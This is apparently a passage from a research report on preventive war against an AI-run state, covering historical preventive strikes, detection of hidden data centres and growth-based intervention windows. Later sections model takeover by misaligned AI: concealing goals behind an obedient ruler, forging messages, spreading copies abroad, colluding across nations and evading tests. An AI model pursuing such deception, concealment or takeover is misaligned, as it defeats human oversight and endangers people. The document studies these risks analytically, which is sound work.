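From 1945 to 1949 only the US had atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to use force to keep it that way. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the US were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In a 1950 speech, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned the speech.

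The US held back in large part because officials doubted an attack would work. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and planners didn't expect them to stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. A 1950 strategy paper, NSC-68, added that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. Historians disagree about how serious the debate was. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* argues that thinking about preventive war reached further into the government than earlier accounts had recognised. In a 1953 memo, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, though he later ruled it out.

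A decade later the US considered striking China's nuclear facilities. President Kennedy worried deeply about a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the balance of power and that a strike might only delay China's nuclear program. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who studied the declassified files, found that Kennedy had been seriously interested in a strike, but nobody knows whether he would have ordered one.

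The two decisions depended on different parts of the formula. American leaders expected the Soviet bomb to matter a great deal but doubted they could prevent it without unacceptable consequences. They could have hit the Chinese facilities much more easily, but many of them expected a Chinese bomb to change little.

### Israel's strike on Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb could wipe out Israel. The reactor was also due to start up soon, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material. A single raid could destroy the target, and Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate effectively. Even so, some of Begin's intelligence chiefs opposed the attack.

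Whether Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor worked is still in dispute. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq's weapons effort had lacked direction before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War ended that programme.

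An AI-run state might respond to a limited strike in the same way, by hiding and dispersing whatever survived. It could also rebuild much faster than Iraq. Ten years is a long delay for a nuclear programme that depends on scarce specialists, but automated builders could replace a bombed power station in months.

These are the cases historians write about most, so they can't show how often fast shifts in power lead to war. They do suggest that leaders need more reason to attack than that the time to stop a rival is running out. Begin had a target he could destroy in an afternoon, while the Americans of the late 1940s had no comparable option.

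### A framework for AI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could lead to such wars. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*. Burdette and Demelash wrote the framework for rival AI projects, but it also fits an AI-run state.

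In the formula, Δ corresponds to the shift in the balance of power that leaders expect. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the army, rivals may think they have time to catch up and feel less pressure to attack. An automated build-out looks slow in its first years, so outsiders may feel little pressure during the period when an attack would be easiest.

Leaders also have to judge whether force would work. Burdette and Demelash, like Frelinger and Mueller, recommend making AI industries more resilient to attack, and an AI-run state could do this too.

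The third variable is how much an attack would harm the attacker. The harm could range from diplomatic damage, if the victim traces a cyberattack, to nuclear war. It depends heavily on the target. Attacking a small state without nuclear weapons or allies might carry risks similar to those of attacking Iraq in 1981, but attacking China or the US would be far more dangerous.

Finally, leaders consider whether conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash use "conflict" to mean either war or extreme demands once the rival is stronger. The simple formula assumes such demands, because its rising side always claims as much as it can. Real leaders may expect a friendly country to show restraint, which is one reason Canada doesn't plan to attack the US. Leaders would probably trust a hostile autocrat much less, and might not know what to expect from AI systems with unintended goals.

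Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. Those beliefs closely match the assumptions behind a fast automated build-out. Burdette and Demelash still judge war unlikely in absolute terms.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps another of their findings, that countries are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Mueller also thinks that a country with AGI might use force to protect its lead. An AI-run state could therefore be the attacker. If it automated first, it might strike other countries' chip factories or power stations to stop them from following, and they would lose time and the industry they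 needed to act.

### Reasons for alarm and for doubt

People who want the US to race for superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if these assumptions are right, rivals would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. They might prefer the risk of war to permanent weakness, and hope to keep the war limited by using hackers or conventional missiles.

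According to Katzke and Futerman, a country could avoid this danger if its rivals did not realise what superintelligence means, if it kept its project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. They consider secrecy unlikely, because rivals could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. A state that was also building thousands of factories would have even more to hide. But its rivals could easily believe for a while that they could win. Countries that expect to automate within a year or two may prefer to compete, and discover only later that they have fallen behind.

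Katzke and Futerman also argue that a gradual lead is unlikely to become decisive, because the losing countries would see the outcome coming and intervene long before then. But France and Britain watched Germany rearm for years in the 1930s without stopping it. In the model above, outsiders who face a three-year doubling time also see the outcome coming and still don't fight.

They favour an agreement to refrain from building superintelligence, with inspections. They think countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it believes the others will too. Root (2026) is less hopeful in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest game between the US and China, cooperation produces the most growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the option of a first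 strike makes the rivalry even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the game includes dangers both sides share, such as losing control of AI.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would go to war over AI. Politicians have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the US or China bombing a nuclear-armed country over data centres that look harmless. The last reason would be weaker if the data centres ran another country's army. An AI-run state would also be much more visible than a theoretical prospect, and so harder to dismiss as science fiction.

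But they note that countries have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think governments would be most likely to take such risks if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. AI could also make war more likely by confusing both sides about their chances. If hackers had secretly disabled part of an army, its commanders might enter a war they were bound to lose, while the other side knew it would win.

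AI systems with goals of their own could face the same problem as a rising state. Rendall and colleagues describe a case where people fear that an AI will become more powerful than they are, and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each then has a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. If a misaligned AI took over a state, other countries that openly prepared for war might therefore provoke the attack they feared.

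### Wars that nobody needed

Fearon, who did much to develop the theory of preventive war, thinks AI is a poor reason to start one. He argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a rival's lead in AI doesn't justify panic or dangerous policies, because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive. In the formula, Δ is small for a nuclear-armed country. But this argument concerns the outsiders' own safety, not the safety of the people living under the AI-run state.

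Outsiders' belief that they are running out of time to reverse an AI-run state can also cause the conflict they expect. They will prepare to attack, and the state will see the preparations and build more weapons, which will appear to confirm the outsiders' fears. Mueller thinks that decision-makers' beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive and what it will do matter more for the risk of war than the facts.

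Even planning documents can feed such fears. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* recommended that the US hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report also said that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. A few days later, an AI-generated entry in an OECD database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, said that CNAS had suggested military strikes. A Chinese official who saw only that headline might reasonably have concluded that Americans were preparing to attack.

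The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much harm states can do when they misjudge a threat. The US and its allies justified the war largely by the danger they saw in Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

Outsiders can reduce the risk of attacking a harmless state by waiting for better information, but the state's growth makes waiting risky. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI-run state will turn against them and cause them a loss of 10 units. Attacking it now would use 2 units and have a 50% chance of success. The attack would prevent an average loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 units, for a net gain of 0.5. But there is also a 50% chance that the outsiders would be attacking a state that was never going to harm them.

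Now suppose that outsiders could wait a year, learn for certain whether the state was dangerous, and attack only if it was. If their chance of success had fallen to 40% by then, waiting would bring an average gain of 0.5 × (0.4 × 10 − 2) = 1 unit, twice as much as attacking at once. If it had fallen to 25%, the gain would be only 0.25 units. If it would fall below 30%, outsiders do better on average by attacking before they know whether the state is dangerous. Faster growth therefore makes unnecessary wars more likely, as well as necessary ones.

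## How outsiders would know in time, and what a hidden AI takeover changes

Waiting for better information helps outsiders only if they can get it. They could learn a lot about an AI-run state's power stations and steelworks, but much less about its AI.

### What outsiders could observe

An automated build-out needs so much construction that a state could hardly hide it all. To double its energy output in four years, for example, a state has to add as much capacity as it had at the start. Satellites can photograph the sites without the state's permission, and foreign suppliers would notice its orders for copper, machine tools and precision gears. They should also notice if the orders stopped, since that might mean the state had begun making the parts itself.

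| Sign | How outsiders could observe it | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations, mines and factories | Satellite images | Whether people or robots run them |
| Imports of minerals and machinery | Suppliers' and customs records | How much the state already makes itself |
| Chip purchases | Chipmakers' sales records | How many chips it smuggled in or made |
| Robot output | Factory size, imported parts, exported robots | How long the robots last and how much help they need |
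| Large data centres | Cooling equipment, power supply | Which models run there, and who controls them |

Large data centres need huge chillers, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts combine satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity quite precisely. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well such methods would work for enforcing an AI treaty and concluded that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But a site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

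Sales records help but are incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, but around a million might stay unaccounted for. They also can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries to hide its data centres.

An H100 chip does roughly a million billion calculations a second, the figure Binder uses for a human brain. If that figure is right, a site with 100,000 of these chips could do the thinking of 100,000 people working round the clock, or about 400,000 ordinary employees. That is too few to run a large economy but might be enough for a mid-sized state's army and police. If such a site stayed hidden, the ruler's security forces could keep working even after outsiders bombed every data centre they knew about.

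A state might be able to power such a site in secret. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate at least that much. By comparison, the largest known AI data centre, in Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train AI on 100,000 chips under the sea if it accepted high costs and long delays, but that maintenance would be extremely difficult. A data centre in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain, and the state could pass off the construction as mining.

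People are often the best source on hidden projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking what data centre suppliers know and what people post on social media. Spies and whistleblowers could add more. But an AI-run state would have few human builders or engineers who could talk.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of an American data centre might not show who was using it or how much. An AI-run state would publish far less than American companies do, so outsiders would probably need spies or hackers to learn about its unreleased models.

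### Why the early years look ordinary

Suppose automated industry makes up 1% of a state's output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year.

| Year | Size of automated industry | Share of total output | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | no figure |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8 | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 16 | 13% | 9% |
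| 5 | 32 | 23% | 15% |
| 6 | 64 | 36% | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 53% | 38% |

Until year 4, the economy grows no faster than China's often did without AI. By then automated industry is 16 times its original size, and after three more doublings it is more than half of the economy. Official figures also come out months late, and a ruler could falsify them.

Outsiders could get an earlier warning by tracking automated industry separately, since it doubles from the first year. But many new products double for a few years and then stop. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, asked whether forecasters should extrapolate if production of robots with bodies as good as ours rose from 1,000 a year to 2,000 and then 4,000. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, agreed that manufacturing costs would fall predictably in that case. He worried more about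 repairs, because a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. Six years earlier he had written that delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still hadn't.

Outsiders who counted only robots could raise a false alarm. They would learn more from how long the robots lasted and whether factories were running with fewer human workers, but satellites can't easily show either.

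### The missile gap

American intelligence greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have by 1961. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more of these missiles than the US. In February 1960 a national intelligence estimate predicted 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, after new spy satellites had photographed much of the country, the intelligence agencies put the number at 10 to 25. The Soviet Union apparently had about four.

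The 1960 prediction was at least 35 times too high, and the agencies took 19 months to correct it. By then, the fear of a missile gap had lasted almost four years. An industry that doubled every year would grow threefold in 19 months and about fifteenfold in almost four years.

The agencies then made the opposite mistake. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared a decade of official American forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had nearly always been too low. The same error would be more dangerous with an AI-run state, because outsiders might discover it too late to act.

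Today's satellites would find missile launchers much sooner. But analysts in 1961 could settle the question by counting launchers, and no similar count would measure what an AI system can do.

### Ambiguity and belief

In her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. When countries can't tell what a rival's technology can do or is for, they assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the US and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because much of the progress is in private code and data.

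Kreps concludes that fast, open development might be safer than slow, secret development. She assumes that rivals could at least see test results and how much computing each side used. An AI-run state would have little reason to share either. Faster growth would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also leave other countries less time to intervene. In the same collection, Miles Brundage sees speed itself as a danger, because competitors who hurry neglect safety.

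Delaney thinks a leap to superintelligence would probably take months or years, long enough for a rival with good spies to notice. He adds that stealing information about a new technology is much easier than predicting its effects. A government might know exactly what an AI-run state was building and still not expect it to become a threat.

Karl Mueller argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. The missile gap fits this well. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960 and, as president, sped up American missile production in early 1961, months before the agencies corrected their estimate. With an AI-run state, analysts might instead be right about the danger but fail to convince a president who had heard similar warnings before.

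### How long coalitions take to act

Once a government is convinced, it may still need allies. The table shows how long it took several coalitions to act after a danger became public, and how much an industry that doubled every year would have grown in that time.

| Danger | Joint action | Delay | Growth of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya's crackdown on protesters, February 2011 | Air strikes, March 2011 | 1 month | 1.1 times |
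| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | Air campaign, January 1991 | 5½ months | 1.4 times |
| Massacres in Kosovo, early 1998 | NATO bombing, March 1999 | 13 months | 2.1 times |
| War in Bosnia, April 1992 | Sustained NATO bombing, August 1995 | 3 years 5 months | 11 times |
| Exposure of Iran's secret enrichment plant, August 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months | 20 times |

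Iran is the closest parallel to an AI-run state that grows without attacking anyone. Governments disagreed about what Iran intended, and after more than four years they had agreed only on limited sanctions. They had much less to argue about when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and they spent most of the delay moving troops and seeking UN approval.

These cases suggest that a coalition would take about six months to act if the state attacks a neighbour, and one to four years if it only builds. Even that may be optimistic, because the coalition eventually acted in all five cases and none of the targets could do much harm to the countries that intervened.

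Preparation can save a lot of time. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves within days, partly because they had spent months planning sanctions. Governments that had agreed in advance how to respond to an automated build-out might also act quickly, but they would have to take the danger seriously before there was much evidence of it.

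### Why misaligned AI systems would wait

So far, outsiders at least know who rules the state, but after a misaligned AI takeover they might not. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), an AI system with goals of its own has an incentive to hide them until humans can no longer interfere.

How long that takes depends partly on when AI stops needing people. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. They would have to mine the quartz for their own chips and repair their own power plants. In her discussion with Lee, she put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Lee put it at under 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. He pointed out that much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. He thought that if those workers all disappeared,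 the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Lee and Cotra both expect an intermediate stage like the one Davidson and Hadshar describe, in which AI directs the people who do the remaining physical work. Lee thinks this stage could come a decade or more before robots can do everything and would require tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough.

During those years, misaligned systems in control of a state would have good reason to keep the ruler in place. The workers may accept orders from a head of state but not from a machine. Foreign companies will sell chips and gears to an ordinary dictatorship, but might stop if they learned that AI had taken over. The ruler might not know about the takeover, because the systems could write the reports and recommend decisions for the ruler to sign.

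*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that an AI system's growing power, unlike a human coup, might look natural and beneficial. The system could make thousands of small changes to how an organisation takes decisions and passes on information, none of them alarming by itself. People may also notice that a system is misaligned and keep using it. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* compares these users to medieval lords, who didn't need their serfs to love them as long as the serfs kept working.

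The clearest evidence of a takeover may therefore appear only once the AI systems can operate without human workers and foreign suppliers, when an embargo would no longer hurt them. But they might act openly before they are fully self-sufficient if they had enough stored fuel and spare chips to keep running while they built the missing factories.

### Does an obedient coup show that the AI is aligned?

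Readers of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups debated what it would show if someone used AI to seize a country and the AI still obeyed afterwards. One thought the remaining risk of AI takeover would then be much lower. Plotters have to trust the AI with power and can't easily use people to control it, because most people oppose the coup. A misaligned AI would have an excellent opportunity to take power itself, so an AI that handed power to the plotters was probably aligned.

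Another participant replied that if humans had been useful to AI systems in taking over a country, they would probably remain useful for some time. He also argued that a world that had failed to prevent coups had probably neglected alignment too, because some precautions, such as testing AI systems for hidden goals and protecting them from tampering, help prevent both coups and misalignment.

The first participant partly conceded the point, saying that people might reasonably call it an AI takeover already if the AI systems were almost certain to end up in control and were keeping the ruler only because it was convenient for international politics.

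The disagreement is mostly about how likely a misaligned system is to wait. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned, and that an aligned system would certainly obey. Seeing the AI obey lowers the chance of misalignment to 9% if a misaligned system would wait one time in ten, but only to 47% if it would wait nine times in ten.

While the state still needs human workers and imports, a misaligned system would probably wait to disobey, so obedience is weak evidence that a system is aligned. It becomes better evidence once the system has nothing to gain by waiting, but by then outsiders may be unable to intervene.

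Plotters might also make misalignment more likely. Another argument in the Forethought discussion was that they would train AI to hide its loyalties and pass safety tests, or would follow AI-written plans they didn't fully understand. An AI that can conceal its loyalty to a general can use the same skills to conceal its own goals.

### Why the disguise might fail

Misaligned systems might have to attempt a takeover early. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI that expects its developers to replace it may act even if it isn't sure of success. The ruler of an AI-run state would probably want better models every few months, so each system might have only a short time to act. A failed attempt could warn the ruler and the rest of the world while outsiders could still respond. But if the current systems do the research that produces the next ones, they might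 be able to pass on their goals, and would then have less reason to hurry.

People might also detect misaligned AI before it took control, though Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether they would. Researchers have already caught AI systems deceiving people and knowingly breaking rules. But the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. An autocrat who had replaced most officials with AI would have few people left to run such tests, and might not tell other countries about a bad result. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent.

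The AI systems might have different goals and work against each other. A ruler could use several models from different developers and reward any that exposed another's takeover plans. A system that expected to lose out in a takeover might also warn foreign governments. Such disclosures are less likely if copies of a single model run the whole state. Even systems with different goals might agree to divide power among themselves, since each would have something to fear from the humans.

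Some AI systems might never attempt a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that many classic warnings assume AI systems could take over very easily, in many different ways. If takeover were harder, a system would have to weigh its chance of success against what it might lose. A system that already got much of what it wanted by serving the ruler might not take the risk.

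Concealment is still possible, but the systems would have to keep it up for years. If robots replace the last workers soon after AI takes over the administration, misaligned systems need to hide for only a short time. If Lee is right that the intermediate stage would be long, they have many more chances to make a mistake.

### What would change for outsiders

An autocrat who discovered the takeover might ask other countries for help, and could tell them where the data centres were and how to shut them down. Intervening at a government's invitation is also much easier to defend in law. But the request would probably have to travel over networks that the AI systems controlled, and they could block it or forge a different one to lure foreign troops into a trap. Outsiders would also have to decide whether to rescue a dictator who would presumably want to stay in power afterwards.

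If the ruler is only a figurehead, threats and offers to the ruler achieve little. Outsiders might try to bargain with the AI systems directly, for example by promising not to attack if the systems stopped expanding. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a deal with a self-preserving AI could benefit both sides but would probably last only until the AI was strong enough to take over. Outsiders might also not know whether the copy of the AI they were talking to could speak for the other copies.

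Whether outsiders knew they were dealing with AI would matter a great deal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which players acted as senior US security officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four runs, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible if AI agents were responsible, because the agents had spread so widely. A government that mistook a takeover by misaligned AI for ordinary aggression might prepare for war with a ruler who was also a victim of the takeover.

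Defeating the AI systems in one country might not be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. If the state had been selling AI services, copies might already be running in its customers' data centres. A hundred chips in a shipping container might keep a copy running, and outsiders would have little chance of finding every copy.

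The same model might also be working for the countries that want to intervene. Few companies make the most advanced AI, so the state's army and its opponents' intelligence agencies could easily be using copies of one system. If the copies in one country are misaligned, those in the others probably are too. The copies that analyse satellite pictures for outsiders could overlook new power stations, and those that control their drones could fail on the first day of an attack. Outsiders could check the analysis with human experts or with models from other developers, but this would take longer. Replacing the AI in their weapons could take months or years, while the state's industry kept growing.

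## Estimating the time available

The examples below combine growth, relative size, defence and warning time for an imaginary state that produces 15% of world output when its automated growth begins. They are illustrations, and changing almost any input changes the estimated time available by years.

These estimates rest on the assumption that military strength is proportional to output. This is crude, because outsiders also have the weapons they made earlier and the state may spend a larger share of its output on arms than they do. I use two possible deadlines. Outsiders might be able to win until the state's output matches everyone else's combined, which would require it to grow 5.7-fold relative to the rest of the world. Or the state might be safe from invasion once its output reaches a third of theirs, because it would be defending its own territory. That would require 1.9-fold relative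 growth.

### If rivals automate a year later

Suppose every automated economy doubles its output every two years, and the rest of the world starts automating a year after the state. During that year the state's output grows 1.4-fold relative to theirs, and the ratio then stays the same. The state ends up with 20% of world output, or a quarter of what its rivals produce. That is less than a third, so growth alone never closes the intervention window. Outsiders would be as strong relative to the state in year twenty as in year two, although by year twenty the state might have buried its data centres or built nuclear weapons.

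The next table shows how long a head start the state would need to reach each deadline if its rivals' output stays constant until they automate and then doubles as fast as the state's.

| Doubling time | Head start needed to reach a third of rivals' output | Head start needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 months | 8 weeks | 5 months |

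The lags between today's AI models are three to ten months. If industrial lags were that short, a state that doubled its output every year would not reach either deadline. If it doubled its output every two months, most lags in that range would be long enough for it to reach both.

### If the state automates alone

In both hypothetical build-outs below, no other country automates and the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. In the fast one, the state reinvests everything it can, runs its equipment round the clock and completes its first three doublings after 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years. In the slower one, it saves half its output, construction takes six months, and the doublings are complete after 4.3, 6.6 and 8.4 years, assuming the third takes 1.8 years.

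Outsiders also need time to recognise the danger and agree on what to do. The table subtracts either one or three years for this, counted from the day automated growth begins.

| Build-out | State is safe when it produces | Deadline | Time left after a one-year delay | After a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | a third of rivals' output | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | none |
| Fast | as much as its rivals | 4.6 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
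| Slower | a third of rivals' output | 4.6 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Slower | as much as its rivals | 8.1 years | 7.1 years | 5.1 years |

The slow start gives outsiders much more time to act. If the state's economy started with the fastest-growing mix of industries, the state would reach a third of its rivals' output in about eleven months under the fast build-out, instead of 2.4 years, and outsiders who needed a year to act would be too late.

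But outsiders probably wouldn't start preparing on the first day. In the early years the state's overall growth could look ordinary, and it would be building steelworks rather than missiles. Suppose outsiders become alarmed only when the state's output has doubled. In the fast build-out, its output reaches a third of theirs at almost exactly that moment. In the slower one, they have about three months left before it does. They have made no use of the time the slow start gave them, which is 2.4 years in the fast build-out and 4.3 years in the slower one.

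Outsiders who wait for the first doubling have more time if the state has to match its rivals to be safe, with 2.2 years in the fast build-out and 3.8 in the slower one. A further year of negotiation would still leave them some time in both cases. Three years would leave them about ten months in the slower build-out and no time in the fast one.

### If output doubles every two months

With more advanced technology, the state might eventually double its output every two months. A six-month head start at that pace would multiply its output by eight, enough to raise its share of world output from 15% to 59%. It would reach a third of its rivals' output in eight weeks and match them in five months, so a coalition that took a year to agree could not act in time.

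This pace is unlikely at the beginning of a build-out, since Binder estimates four to eight months per doubling for methods that industry has already used. But a rivalry could start slowly and speed up later. If a rival stays a year behind, the state has 1.4 times the rival's output when output doubles every two years, and 64 times when it doubles every two months. Outsiders who concluded from the early years that a one-year lag was harmless could be badly wrong.

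Doubling every two months also couldn't last long on Earth. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder's essay on energy, estimates that covering all the world's land with short-lived solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts. The world uses 18 now, so energy use could double only 8.4 times, which would take 17 months. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the panels need, would run out at around 100 terawatts, after about five months. But factories could extract iodine from seawater, and engineers could probably design panels without caesium.

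A state that stayed within its borders would run out of land sooner. Suppose it has 5% of the world's land, 15% of its energy and a six-month head start, and that output depends only on energy. It overtakes everyone else in month five but has used up its land by month fourteen. Its rivals have much more land and pass it about a month later. The state would therefore be ahead for only about ten months, unless it used them to seize foreign land, build at sea or expand into space. Countries that survived those months without losing territory might get a second chance to reverse the AI-run state.

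### If the state has nuclear weapons

If the rulers inherit a secure nuclear arsenal, outsiders cannot invade at any point in these examples. They can still try an embargo until the state makes its own chips and machine tools. If that takes five years and outsiders need one year to agree, an embargo could slow the state down for the remaining four. If they need three years to agree, that falls to two years. Either way, the embargo is unlikely to remove the rulers.

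A state without nuclear weapons might build them during the slow start. The Manhattan Project took the US about three years with 1940s technology. If the state could within three years field weapons that would survive an attack, the deadline for invasion would be three years or less in every row of the last table. Outsiders would lose more than five of their eight years in the case where the state builds out more slowly and has to match their output. They might therefore learn more by watching for uranium enrichment than by measuring steel output.

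### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts by assuming that the build-out is the slower one, that the state is safe once it produces a third of its rivals' output, and that other countries take two years to recognize the problem and agree to act. Each row changes one assumption.

| Change | Time outsiders have left to invade |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.6 years |
| Recognition and agreement take one year | 3.6 years |
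| Recognition and agreement take three years | 1.6 years |
| Fast build-out | 0.4 years |
| State is safe only when it matches its rivals | 6.1 years |
| State is safe at a sixth of their output | none |
| State starts with 2% of world output | 9.1 years |
| State starts with 25% of world output | none |
| Rivals automate a year after the state | no deadline from growth |
| State has a secure nuclear arsenal | none |

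Nuclear weapons aside, the estimate changes most if rivals automate too. If they start a year after the state, it never reaches a third of their output, as long as each doubling takes more than about 13 months. Outsiders who can't agree on an intervention might therefore do better to build their own automated industry. That wouldn't remove the state's rulers, but it would keep the deadline from passing while outsiders were still deciding.

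If rivals don't automate, the time available depends mostly on the military threshold. Outsiders have more than six years if the state must match their output to be safe. They have no time if a sixth of their output is enough, because a state with 15% of world output starts just above that level. Nobody has measured this threshold for armies of machines, so a more precise growth model wouldn't make the estimate much more precise.

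Better technology could lower the threshold further. In their Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed why producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy today takes about 30 years to double. But the comparison is misleading early in a build-out, because a state that doubles its output by duplicating its existing factories gets more weapons without getting more advanced ones. The argument is much stronger if AI also does the state's research.

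Each month cut from the delay adds only one month of usable time, so the delay looks less important in the table. In the fast build-out, however, cutting it from two years to one would increase the usable time from about five months to seventeen. Outsiders also have more control over their own preparations than over the state's growth rate or starting size.

### AI 2027 and its revised dates

The best-known dated scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with colleagues in 2025. In its darker ending, AI surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. From 2028, the US and China set up special economic zones where AI directs factory construction. By the end of 2028, these zones make a million robots a month, and the robot economy doubles in less than a year. The American and Chinese AI systems secretly make a deal, and in mid-2030 they kill nearly everyone.

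This is considerably faster than the examples above. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI could convert factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War, though they are very unsure. The American conversion took about three years, so one run by AI would take about seven months. A million robots a month is 12 million a year. That is near the top of the range that Denain and Rivière think the world could reach by the end of 2030 without unusual luck, and *AI 2027* reaches it two years earlier. But Denain and Rivière assumed that people would run the factories, while *AI 2027* has superintelligent managers.

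Even on this schedule, people have more than two years between losing political control and losing the physical means to fight back. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI then waits, because people still have the stronger physical forces and nuclear weapons, and it loses almost nothing by delaying a few years. At first its robot economy also depends on human mines and trade. Outsiders could seriously harm it during this period, but they have no reason to try because the AI appears obedient, and in this scenario their failure to recognize the takeover matters more than how fast the economy grows.

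The forecasts behind the scenario have moved both later and earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

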